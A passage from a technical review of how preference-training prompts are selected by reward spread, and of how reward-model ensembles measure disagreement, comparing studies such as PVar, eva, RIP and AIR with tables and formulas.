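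This would mean that the weighting caused the poor result, rather than variance as a measure. A simple test would be to sample prompts in proportion to the standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the gap. The squaring wouldn't matter under a simple cutoff, such as keeping the top half of the prompts, because it doesn't change their order.

One of the paper's plots fits this account. It shows variance heavily concentrated at low values and the gap more evenly spread, as squaring would produce. But another plot shows only a weak correlation between variance and the reward advantage, which is the gap in eva's default setting. Given the inequality above, that weak correlation is hard to explain unless most prompts have gaps of similar size. In that case, drawing prompts in proportion to the gap would be nearly the same as drawing them with equal weights, and selection would explain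 little of the gap's 2.6-point lead.

### Selection without rewriting

Ye and colleagues also trained on the selected prompts without rewriting them, which is the more relevant test for a developer who only wants to choose among existing prompts. Arena-Hard scores were 55.3 when eva sampled prompts with weights based on the gap, and 56.1 when it took the prompts with the widest gaps. Both are below the 57.5 from rewriting prompts drawn with equal weights, so rewriting helped more than selection on this benchmark. On AlpacaEval, both models scored slightly below the first-round model, at 54.2 and 54.1.

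The rise from 51.6 to 55.3 may not come from selection, because a second round of DPO with fresh responses often helps by itself and nobody trained on a random quarter of the same prompts for comparison. Training on another 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts gave 59.8, just below eva's 60.1. This comparison somewhat favors the new prompts, which were unseen and about four times as numerous as the selected quarter. Still, someone with a supply of unused prompts had little to gain from eva in this setting.

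Ye and colleagues also replaced DPO with three related algorithms, and eva's advantage over new UltraFeedback prompts was sometimes larger than with DPO. Its Arena-Hard lead was 1.2 points with SPPO, 3.1 with ORPO and 6.1 with SimPO. These runs tested the complete system without an equal-weights version for comparison, so the effect of selecting prompts can't be separated from the effect of rewriting them.

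The appendix to Ye and colleagues' paper gives reason to be cautious about these single runs. With 10,000 prompts per round, the second round of plain DPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 51.6 to 59.8, but with 20,000 it lowered the score from 53.2 to 47.0. Doubling the data thus left the final score 12.8 points lower. That difference exceeds the gap between the best and worst measures in the table above, so something unrelated to the choice of measure can move these scores by more than the choice of measure did. They say they had no time for an extensive search over training settings, which may explain the drop.

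### Later tests

No one seems to have replicated the PVar experiments as of December 2026, but Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) partly replicated eva in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*. They re-implemented eva's selection rule and rewriting templates with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained with GRPO on 4,000 WildChat prompts, and a larger model graded each response against a checklist written for the prompt.

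Averaged over three instruction-following benchmarks, eva scored 51.0, compared with 50.5 for training on unchanged prompts and 50.2 for rewriting prompts without regard to the policy. The differences are in the same direction as in the original result, but they are tiny. The standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 come from repeated evaluation of the trained models and don't include variation between training runs.

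Kim and colleagues did better with nearly the opposite selection, averaging 52.0. They look for prompts where two responses are indistinguishable in quality, then add a requirement to make the prompts harder. In one example, every response to a request for a workplace email scored 100, and also asking for the name of a specific company policy made the scores differ.

Part of the advantage over eva could come from appending a requirement instead of rewriting the whole prompt, so a fairer comparison is with a variant that also rewrites. On a narrower set of three scores, that variant averaged 42.9, and eva's average works out at 42.5. Rewriting the prompts with indistinguishable responses therefore did at least as well as rewriting those with the widest gaps. But selecting prompts simply by their low variance in reward didn't help. Adding requirements to the prompts with the lowest spread gave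 42.5, slightly less than the 42.8 from adding them to random prompts.

The most careful test of a related idea uses mathematics problems. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models with pass/fail rewards. Their filter predicts how often the model will solve each of 24 candidate problems. For training, it selects six with a predicted success rate close to one half, where the variance of a pass/fail reward is highest, and two others at random. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and compared the filter with random selection from the same candidates.

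With the same number of generated tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, and made no significant difference on the other four. When the first model was trained for twice as long, its gain from the filter shrank to 0.5 points.

Finding effects of this size took 54 and 60 pairs of runs. The smaller gain has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.1, which implies that the difference between a filtered run and an ordinary run had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across seeds. In a single pair, the filtered run would have scored lower more than a quarter of the time. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 16 pairs for a good chance of detecting a one-point gain. Large models trained with DPO may vary more or less than these small ones, but Guo and colleagues and Ye and colleagues report one score per setting, so their results don't show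 how much.

Singh and colleagues also found that spread didn't predict where the filter would help. At the standard learning rate, the filter increased the share of problems with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them. The gains appeared mainly where the model was failing more than half of the candidate problems, so choosing problems with a success rate near one half meant choosing easier ones. When they kept the model and candidate problems the same but aimed for a success rate of one quarter instead of one half, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on one model and 1.0 points lower on the other.

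Spread and difficulty could also be confounded in preference data. In the eva comparison, sampling prompts by their average reward, which doesn't measure spread, gave 58.5 on Arena-Hard. That was a point above weighting prompts equally and only 1.6 points below sampling them by reward gap. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues compared high-spread and low-spread prompts with the same average reward.

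## Which experiments find the opposite, and can the two be reconciled?

Two studies from 2025 found that training on prompts with a narrow spread of scores produces better models than training on prompts with a wide spread. The quality of the worst response explains part of the disagreement, because a very bad response also widens the spread. The other proposed explanations are either untested or fit only one of the studies.

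### A wide gap as a sign of an unclear prompt

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, judge a prompt by the responses it gets. If a prompt is unclear, the model has to guess what the user wants and sometimes guesses wrong, so the responses vary a lot and the worst ones are poor. Their filter, RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences), therefore keeps a prompt only if its reward gap is small and its rejected response is both long and fairly high-scoring.

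They started from WildChat, removed the non-English prompts and about 70,000 requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and used 20,000 of the rest. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the public reward model ArmoRM scored them. They then ran DPO on the best and worst responses to each prompt. They tried cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each measure. The best run used the median for all three measures, which left 4,538 prompts.

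They then applied the same cut-offs to Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct, with 32 responses to each of 40,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 17,725 passed. WildBench, in the last column, is a set of 1,024 difficult user queries, and a judge model grades the responses to them with checklists.

| Model and training prompts | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
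| 8B, no further training | 20.9 | 21.8 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| 8B, all 20,000 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| 8B, RIP | 57.8 | 57.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| 70B, no further training | 38.9 | 41.5 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| 70B, all 40,000 | 54.3 | 51.6 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| 70B, RIP | 67.7 | 73.2 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

The 8B model's length-controlled gain of 9.4 points is several times larger than most of the gains from choosing high-spread prompts, and far too large to come from the choice of benchmark questions. Longer answers don't explain the gain, since the RIP model's answers were slightly shorter than those of the model trained on all the prompts. The smaller dataset doesn't explain it either, because models trained on unfiltered prompts did worse than RIP at every dataset size tested.

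Some of the headline figures need adjusting. Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that RIP raises the 70B model's Arena-Hard score from 67.5 to 82.9, but 67.5 is the off-the-shelf model's score. Ordinary DPO on all the prompts already raises it to 70.5, so the filter adds 12.4 points. For the 8B model, the abstract gives gains of 8.7% on Arena-Hard and 9.9% on WildBench, but the table shows gains of 5.2 and 4.1 points. The WildBench figure is a relative gain, and the Arena-Hard figure matches neither the relative nor the absolute gain.

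RIP would almost certainly drop "How to hack a computer?", the prompt that Guo and colleagues use to show why a wide spread is valuable. Refusals are short and tend to score low, so a prompt that sometimes gets one fails RIP's tests on the rejected response. Yu and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 refused it at least once in three tries, and found that filtering cut the share of unsafe WildChat prompts from 12.3% to zero. A model trained on the remaining prompts sees few examples that contrast a refusal with a working attack, and none of the three benchmarks is designed to measure whether that matters. Yu and colleagues leave safety tests to future work.

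### How much of RIP's gain comes from the gap?

The gap filter added little to most of the benchmark scores. With only the two filters on the rejected response, 6,762 prompts remained, and the 8B model scored 57.1 on the length-controlled win rate, 42.3 on Arena-Hard and 45.5 on WildBench. Adding the gap filter raised these scores by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1 points. The raw win rate rose more, from 52.9 to 57.2.

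With HelpSteer2 as the training data, RIP raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2 to 34.6. But the best run filtered only on the length of the rejected response, so this result isn't evidence for or against filtering by reward gap.

The gap does have an effect of its own in a smaller test. Yu and colleagues trained the 8B model on different parts of the WildChat data and used ArmoRM to score its answers to 470 validation prompts.

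| Prompts kept | Validation score |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 0.1831 |
| Random half | 0.1820 |
| Half with the widest gaps | 0.1799 |
| Half with the narrowest gaps | 0.1854 |
| Quarter with the narrowest gaps | 0.1841 |
| Half with the highest rejected reward | 0.1857 |
| Top 40% by rejected reward | 0.1880 |
| All three RIP filters | 0.1898 |

The three half-size subsets rank in the opposite order to the one Guo and colleagues found. Keeping the half of the prompts with the narrowest reward spread gives about a third of RIP's total gain, while the best filter based only on the rejected response's reward gives nearly three quarters.

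This experiment used ArmoRM both to select the data and to grade the results, which might bias the grades toward its own selection. This is less of a concern for HelpSteer2, where the gaps come from human ratings and ArmoRM was used only for grading. The order was the same there, with scores of 0.1482 for the narrowest quarter, 0.1458 for all the prompts and 0.1441 for the widest quarter.

RIP still helps with fewer than 64 responses per prompt. The full filter raised the validation score by 0.0039 with eight responses, compared with 0.0067 with 64. The length-controlled gain also depends on the scorer, falling from 9.4 points to 4.2 when Llama 3.1-405B replaced ArmoRM.

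*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tested RIP-style filtering independently on a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, and reports that it lowered average benchmark scores by 1.1 points for a Llama model and 0.7 for a Qwen model. It concludes that high reward gaps don't guarantee good training signals. This conclusion is odd because RIP removes prompts with high gaps, so the paper may have applied the rule backwards. That would be an easy mistake to make, because the RIP paper's appendix misprints the gap condition as "greater than" for its main runs.

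### Low variance across a pool of models

He, Zhang and colleagues (*AIR*, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with responses from many models. The responses came from a pool of 17 open models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama variant they were training. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-4. They took five responses to each prompt, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score each response from 0 to 9, and computed the variance of the five scores. They trained separate models on prompts with a variance of at most 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, and above 3.

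The low-variance prompts did best on all six benchmarks, with leads of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. They also did 2.2 points better on average than prompts that two language models had given top scores for quality.

When Qwen2.5-72B did the scoring, low variance was again best on every benchmark except Eurus, a suite of mostly coding, maths and reasoning tests. He and colleagues also say their key findings hold for UltraFeedback prompts, but the results they give for those prompts compare only different ways of asking for scores, not levels of variance.

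"Low variance" is fairly broad here, since five whole-number scores with a variance of 1.5 or less can still have a gap of 3 points between the highest and lowest, as in (6, 7, 8, 8, 9). A variance above 3 requires a gap of at least 4. The LLM-jp-4 team, who scored helpfulness from 1 to 10, dropped prompts with gaps below 2. So a prompt with a 3-point gap can count as low-variance here and still pass the LLM-jp-4 filter.

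The number of distinct prompts may also have affected the comparison. He and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs in each experiment, but had only 33,717 ShareGPT prompts after removing long ones. Three separate groups can't each get 30,000 pairs from that pool unless many prompts supply several pairs. Since high variance was less common, the high-variance group probably had the fewest prompts and repeated them the most.

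### Small implicit gaps are a different quantity

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also recommend small gaps, but their method selects pairs rather than prompts and measures the gap with DPO's implicit reward, not an external reward model. They use a model already trained with DPO to compute the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. They then train a different model on the 10% of existing pairs with the smallest values.

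On four datasets, the selected tenth beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. On one of the four, the random tenth also beat the full dataset, scoring 19.6 against 18.1. This strengthens the doubt about Guo and colleagues' top tenth, because they compared it only with the full dataset.

The theory behind the method is weak. Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with a gap near zero produce the largest gradients, because they mistakenly take the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ in the DPO gradient to peak at $\Delta = 0$. The factor keeps growing as the gap becomes negative. It also depends on the implicit rewards of the model being trained, not those of the model that selected the pairs. At the start of training, these rewards are all zero. Because Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, they first keep pairs where the selecting model gives the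 rejected response the higher implicit reward. Some of these will be hard cases and others will be mislabeled.

A pair can have a small implicit gap and a wide external one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, score each pair by the size of its external gap minus the size of its implicit gap, which favors pairs that the reward model separates clearly and the policy doesn't. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the top 40% of pairs. Selecting by this score worked better than selecting by either gap alone. Compared with a random 40%, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the Arena-Hard score by 4.7 and 7.1.

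They ignore the sign of each gap to avoid bad labels. In one of their examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favored the right answer by 5.5. A signed difference would rank this pair near the top.

Huang and colleagues also tested eva's method of favoring prompts with wide external gaps, and the result depended on the training loss. They added the 10,000 rewritten prompts with the widest gaps to Llama's training data and compared this with adding 10,000 unused UltraFeedback prompts. The wide-gap prompts led to a lower Arena-Hard score with DPO (31.4 against 35.0) and a higher one with SimPO (32.6 against 28.5).

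### The designs side by side

| | Yu and colleagues (RIP) | He and colleagues (AIR) | Guo and colleagues (PVar) | Ye and colleagues (eva) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Narrow gap | Low variance | High PVar | Wide gap |
| Who wrote the responses | The policy | A pool of 17 models | The policy | The policy |
| Responses per prompt | 64 (8B) or 32 (70B) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompt pool in the main tests | WildChat, with many unclear prompts | ShareGPT, with only long prompts removed | UltraFeedback (curated) and Chatbot Arena (user conversations) | UltraFeedback (curated) |
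| Scorer | ArmoRM | Llama-3.1-70B, from 0 to 9 | Skywork, 8B | ArmoRM |
| Pairs | Best versus worst | From the scores, exact rule not given | Best versus worst | Best versus worst |
| Equal dataset sizes | Only in the validation tests | Equal numbers of pairs, not of prompts | Yes | Yes |

The sharpest conflict is between RIP's validation test and the PVar experiments. Both teams trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own responses, paired the best response to each prompt with the worst, and compared halves of the prompt set. Training on the high-spread half gave the best results in the PVar experiments but the worst in RIP's test.

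The two studies also differ in their overall win rates. DPO on unfiltered WildChat prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.4, while Guo and colleagues' random half of UltraFeedback gave 34.9. That gap is larger than the effect of selection in either study, so other differences between the setups have a large effect.

The studies also don't share a scale for what counts as wide. In RIP, the median gap between the best and worst of 64 responses was only 0.042 on ArmoRM's scale, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to a 51% preference for the best response. Skywork's scores for a single prompt can span more than ten points.

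### Do noisy prompts explain the conflict?

Yu and colleagues' theory may reconcile the two findings. A wide reward gap would often mean that the prompt is unclear if the pool is messy, but that the model has something to learn if the pool is clean. WildChat is messy. It includes film scripts and code with no instruction attached, and GPT-4 rated 31.6% of the 20,000 prompts as low quality.

But the gap is a poor indicator of low-quality prompts. The gap filter lowered the low-quality share only to 26.5%, while the filter on rejected reward lowered it to 7.9%. If the gap filter kept half of the prompts, about 37% of the wide-gap half were low quality, only slightly above the share in the whole pool. Yu and colleagues note that prompts with larger gaps "are not necessarily low-quality". Many are short technical questions that leave out details.

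The PVar results also go against this explanation. If noise made wide spreads harmful, high-PVar prompts should have helped less on Chatbot Arena's user conversations than on the curated UltraFeedback. They helped more, with a length-controlled lead over random prompts of 2.6 and 3.4 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with 1.3 and 0.2 on UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues found no harm from eva's wide-gap rule on WildChat itself, although they trained with GRPO. Chatbot Arena may be cleaner than WildChat, but nobody has rated both with the same judge. Noise may explain part of RIP's success, but it seems a weak way to reconcile the experiments.

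An unclear prompt can be rewritten instead of discarded. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) proposes rewriting a prompt when its lower-scored response falls below a threshold, then sampling again until both responses pass or the attempts run out.

### Spread between models

In AIR, the variance depends partly on which models wrote the five responses. The models' average scores ranged from 3.6 for Phi-3-mini to 7.1 for Llama-3.1-70B. If Phi-3-mini is one of the five and scores 3.6, and the other four each score 6.6, the average for the rest of the pool, the sample variance is 1.8. That is too high for the low-variance group, however clear the prompt is. If models are drawn at random, Phi-3-mini would be among the five 29% of the time.

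Pairs from such prompts may also teach the policy to recognize which model wrote a response. He et al. tested a similar case. When every chosen response came from the policy and every rejected one from another model, the average score over three benchmarks was 23.4, compared with 29.4 for a mixture. When the roles were reversed, it was 15.9.

This explanation of AIR is plausible, but it remains conjecture because nobody has repeated AIR's variance experiment with responses from a single model. The explanation can't account for RIP, where the policy generated all 64 responses.

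### Low-quality rejected responses

A gap can be wide because the best response is excellent or because the worst is terrible. Several results suggest that the harm comes mostly from the terrible responses. Filtering by the reward of the chosen response barely changed RIP's validation score, while filtering by the reward of the rejected response changed it more than any other single filter. Of the prompts that passed both filters on the rejected response, 67% also had a gap below the median, so the gap overlaps with those two measures.

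AIR tests this more directly by keeping the distribution of score margins the same and varying how good the responses were. Pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average. The level of the scores therefore matters a lot even when the margin doesn't change.

If the bad response itself causes the harm, replacing it should help without dropping any prompts. Yu and colleagues tested this by pairing the best response with one at the 25th percentile. The length-controlled win rate didn't improve (48.2 against 48.4), but Arena-Hard rose from 37.9 to 40.7 and WildBench from 41.5 to 44.5, more than half of RIP's gain on each benchmark. So a bad rejected response seems to do some harm directly, and it is also a sign that the prompt is worth dropping.

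This is the best-supported explanation of why RIP works, but it is less clear whether it also explains the PVar results. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 64 responses is on average about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of five only about 1.2. A prompt with a wide spread in Guo and colleagues' data may therefore still have a tolerable worst response. However, RIP also helped with eight responses per prompt, where the worst is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. The unfiltered runs also got slightly better, rather than worse, as the number of responses grew.

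Guo and colleagues report only the spread, so we don't know how good the responses to high-PVar and low-PVar prompts were. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) plots each prompt by the mean and variance of its response scores, which would show this directly.

### A best middle range

Perhaps moderate spread is best, and each study tested prompts mostly on one side of that optimum. More spread would then appear to help in a study whose prompts mostly fall below the optimum, and to hurt in one whose prompts mostly fall above it.

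AIR provides evidence of such a peak for pairs. Margins of 2 or 3 beat a margin of 1 by 1.3 points on average and margins of 4 or more by 5.4. This fits the variance result, because a low-variance prompt can have a margin of 2 or 3 but never 4. If the training pairs came from the same five responses, the variance experiment also partly tested the effect of the margin.

There is little evidence of a peak for prompts. On WildChat, the half of prompts with the narrowest gaps did better than the narrowest quarter, as expected if there is a peak, but the half also had twice as many prompts. On HelpSteer2, the narrowest quarter did as well as the narrowest half, which shows no sign of a peak. Guo and colleagues compared only halves, which can't show whether there is one. The studies also use different scales, so their results can't be placed on a single curve, and the peak remains conjecture. The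 RAGEN-2 test on quarters of the prompts found no penalty for the highest variance, but it used reinforcement learning on a puzzle, with no pairs and no reward model that could score a response wrongly.

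## What does disagreement among several reward models add?

A wide spread of reward can come from real differences between responses or from the reward model's mistakes, and a single score per response can't separate the two. Using several reward models partly solves this, because a mistake that only one of them makes shows up as disagreement. Disagreement also helps a developer decide where to use labels from a person or a stronger judge, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share. Attempts to choose training data by disagreement have had mixed results, and the latest test on DPO prompts was too small to show whether this helps.

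### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all do the same job. It is useful only if its members differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, lists several ways to make them differ:

- Train the whole reward model several times with different random seeds, and optionally give each copy a different random sample of the preference data.
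- Share one backbone, the large network that turns a prompt and response into a vector, and train several small heads that each turn this vector into a score.
- Share the backbone but give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the backbone's layers behave.
- Train one model and switch off a different random part of it each time it scores a response, which is known as dropout.

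Small heads save compute. *AERO* uses 20 of them, but the backbone processes each response only once. However, all the heads receive the same vector, so none of them can use relevant information that the vector leaves out. Heads trained on the same data may also converge on the same answer, so *AERO* adds a penalty that keeps each one near its own random starting weights.

The reward models can also start from different pretrained models, though this takes more compute. In earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds were more robust to reward hacking than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, but the members still had some failures in common.

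### One number per prompt

The simplest way to measure disagreement on a pair of responses is to count how many reward models prefer each one. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) defines disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that prefer one of the two responses. This is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 0.25 when it is evenly split. With three models it can only be 0 or about 0.22, so it can only separate pairs with unanimous votes from pairs with split votes.

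The variance of the models' predicted probabilities is a finer measure, and it distinguishes disagreement between the models from uncertainty they share. Suppose two models each give a response a 50% chance of being preferred. Their average is 50% and the variance is zero, because both predict that people will split evenly. If one model gives the response 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.20. At least one model is then badly wrong, and a label would help to show which.

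Averaging over all pairs of responses turns either measure into a number for the prompt. *AERO* uses a different one. It samples 20 responses, lets each head vote for the response it scores highest, and computes the entropy of the votes:

$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_i \hat p_i \log \hat p_i$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of heads that vote for response $i$. A unanimous vote gives 0, and an even split between two responses gives 0.69. In one training run the median was typically about 0.41, roughly what 17 votes against 3 would give, and for at least a tenth of the prompts all 20 heads agreed.

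Vote entropy can be misleadingly high on prompts like "Are you an AI assistant?". If all 20 responses are nearly the same, tiny differences between the heads can scatter the votes and push the entropy towards its maximum of 3.0, although there is almost nothing to learn. *AERO* uses a separate filter to exclude pairs that the heads typically rate as close to a coin flip (a probability between 29% and 71%), and it drops the prompt if no pair is left.

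All of these measures are noisy when the ensemble is small. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give the relative error of a variance estimated from $J$ models as $\sqrt{2/(J-1)}$, which is 71% for five models and 32% for twenty. Averaging over a prompt's responses should reduce this error.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose $J$ reward models score the same responses, and $r_{ji}$ is model $j$'s score for response $i$. The variance of all these scores has two parts:

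$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(\bar r_i)}_{\text{between responses}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(r_{ji})\big]}_{\text{between models}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the ensemble's mean score for response $i$. The variance between responses suggests that they differ in quality, while the variance between models suggests that their scores are unreliable measures of quality.

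The table applies this split to two reward models and two responses. The last column shows the variance between models after subtracting each model's average for the prompt from its scores.

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Between responses | Between models | Between models, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores | 8, 3 | 8, 3 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite order | 8, 3 | 3, 8 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
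| Constant offset | 8, 3 | −2, −7 | 6.25 | 25 | 0 |

In the offset case, model 2 scores both responses 10 points lower than model 1 does. Both models score the first response 5 points higher than the second, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 99.3% chance that people prefer it. The models agree completely about the preference, but the variance between their scores is four times as large as when they rank the responses in opposite orders. A developer who ranked prompts by raw variance between models would therefore send the annotator this prompt instead of the one where the models disagree about which response is better.

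Training on comparisons allows such offsets, so a developer should measure disagreement in score differences, or in votes or preference probabilities, which depend only on those differences. For example, *AERO* uses the variance of the score difference across heads to choose the second response of a pair.

Disagreement measures that use each response's score separately need a correction. *RewardUQ* uses the standard deviation between models to build an interval around each score, then combines the intervals for two responses into bounds on the probability that one is preferred to the other. In the offset case, intervals of one standard deviation would give bounds of almost 0 and almost 1, although both models predict a probability of 99.3%. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty during training that pulls the scores towards zero, a step it says people often overlook.

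### Wide gaps collect errors

Errors in a single reward model's scores add to the spread on every prompt, and best-versus-worst pairing then selects the responses whose scores have the largest errors. The top-scoring response is usually good, but its score is usually also too high, and the bottom-scoring response's score is usually too low.

Suppose the true quality of a prompt's responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the reward model adds independent normal errors with standard deviation $\tau$. On average, the share of the observed gap between the best and worst response that reflects real quality is

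$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of the observed gap is error on average. The gap averages 3.3 standard deviations of quality with five responses, of which 1.6 is error, and 5.0 with sixteen, of which 2.5 is error.

The effect is worse when a developer compares prompts, because a reward model is more reliable on some prompts than on others. For example, two prompts might each have five responses and $s = 1$, while the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on the other.

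| Error on the prompt | Observed gap | Real gap in the chosen pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

The prompt that looks twice as good as the other has a training pair with half the real difference. A filter for wide gaps would rank it higher, and the resulting label would be wrong more often. This could partly explain why wide-gap prompts sometimes train worse models, although none of the experiments on spread measured the reward model's error for each prompt.

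*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a more general limit, which holds if large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. The highest-scored of $K$ responses is then overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. That is 1.8 standard deviations for five responses and 2.9 for 64. The same argument limits how far the lowest-scored response is underrated, so the gap between the two can be inflated by up to twice as much.

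### How much does averaging help?

Using the ensemble's mean score reduces these errors, provided the models make different ones. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of two models have correlation $\rho$ on average, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Five models with unrelated errors cut the variance to a fifth. At a correlation of 0.65 they cut it only to 72%.

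Real reward models seem to be closer to the second case. Afrin and Shihab tested four from three families (two DeBERTa models, a Gemma and a Mistral) and found that averaging them removed about as much error as averaging 1.5 independent models would. They had to measure error against another reward model, and any mistake by that model appears as a mistake shared by all four, which makes their errors look more alike than they are.

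On 120 school maths problems with answers a program could check, picking the answer with the highest mean score from five reward models was right 2.8 percentage points more often than picking with a single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the minimum or weighting the models by their errors, did no better than the mean.

An ensemble also gives an estimate of the noise left in the mean. Think of each centred score as the response's quality plus an error $c$ that all the models share and an error $u$ specific to one model. If these are independent, then

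$$\text{variance between responses} = \mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

on average, and the centred variance between models is $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u)$. Dividing that variance by $J-1$ therefore estimates the last term, which the developer can subtract. With five models, a variance of 2 between responses and of 2 between models would leave 1.5 after subtraction. The studies that compared high-spread and low-spread prompts used one scorer at a time, so they couldn't make this correction.

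The shared error $c$ stays in the result, and no calculation on the scores can remove it. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. Adding any amount to a response's quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If every reward model overrates long answers, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were better.

An audit in *AERO* suggests how common such errors can be. In one run, *AERO* examined 6,381 pairs from prompts on which the heads mostly agreed, taking from each prompt the pair on which the ensemble was most confident. The ensemble's preference matched that of the annotator, a larger reward model, on only 76% of these pairs. Heads that share a backbone can evidently agree and still be wrong by the annotator's standard.

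Disagreement can also reflect different standards rather than missing knowledge. Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama and a Mistral reward model on the same responses. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. With models this different, high disagreement may show only that they were trained on data that favoured different qualities. In that case, asking an annotator settles which standard to follow.

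### Seek disagreement or avoid it?

Some methods use prompts on which the reward models disagree, while others guard against disagreement by lowering the reward of any response the models disagree about. Hahami and colleagues study the second kind. One common rule takes the models' mean score minus a multiple of the variance between them, and another takes the lowest score. Lowering the reward stops the policy from exploiting a response that one model has overrated.

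The two approaches are compatible because they suit different sources of labels. When reward models disagree about a pair, a label from a person or a stronger judge is likely to correct at least one of them, but a label from the ensemble itself is likely to be wrong. *AERO* combines the approaches by sending prompts with high vote entropy to the annotator and letting the ensemble label the rest.

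### The early experiments

Asking people about the cases on which models disagree is older than language-model training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this to teach simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They trained three reward predictors on different random samples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

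Christiano and colleagues also ran the system with randomly chosen pairs, and reported that choosing by disagreement worsened performance on some tasks. Gleave and Irving, who later tried the method on language, count an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation, and say that ideally it would estimate how valuable each answer is expected to be.

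In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their active learner repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained a label for the one it ranked as most informative, up to 4,096 labels. They tried selecting the comparison with the highest variance between ensemble members, selecting the one with a prediction closest to 50%, and following a randomly chosen member. Over five seeds, none of these methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

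To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. The ensemble's disagreement only weakly predicted its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar, because all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random initialization of the final layer and the sample of training data.

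The task may also have left little room for improvement. A reward model of the same size trained on all of the roughly 93,000 comparisons agreed with the human labels only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment measured the accuracy of reward models, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for a policy trained on the selected data.

### Are newer uncertainty estimates better?

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on newer models: small heads, LoRA adapters, dropout, and a single linear head with a statistical estimate of its uncertainty. It trains them on three preference datasets, with backbones of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tests them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models.

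No method was best throughout, and the backbone's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads and the single linear head did much better on a backbone already trained as a reward model than on a general-purpose one. On a general-purpose backbone, LoRA adapters and dropout did better. Most earlier work used general-purpose backbones, so *RewardUQ* concludes that much of it could have had better results with a different backbone.

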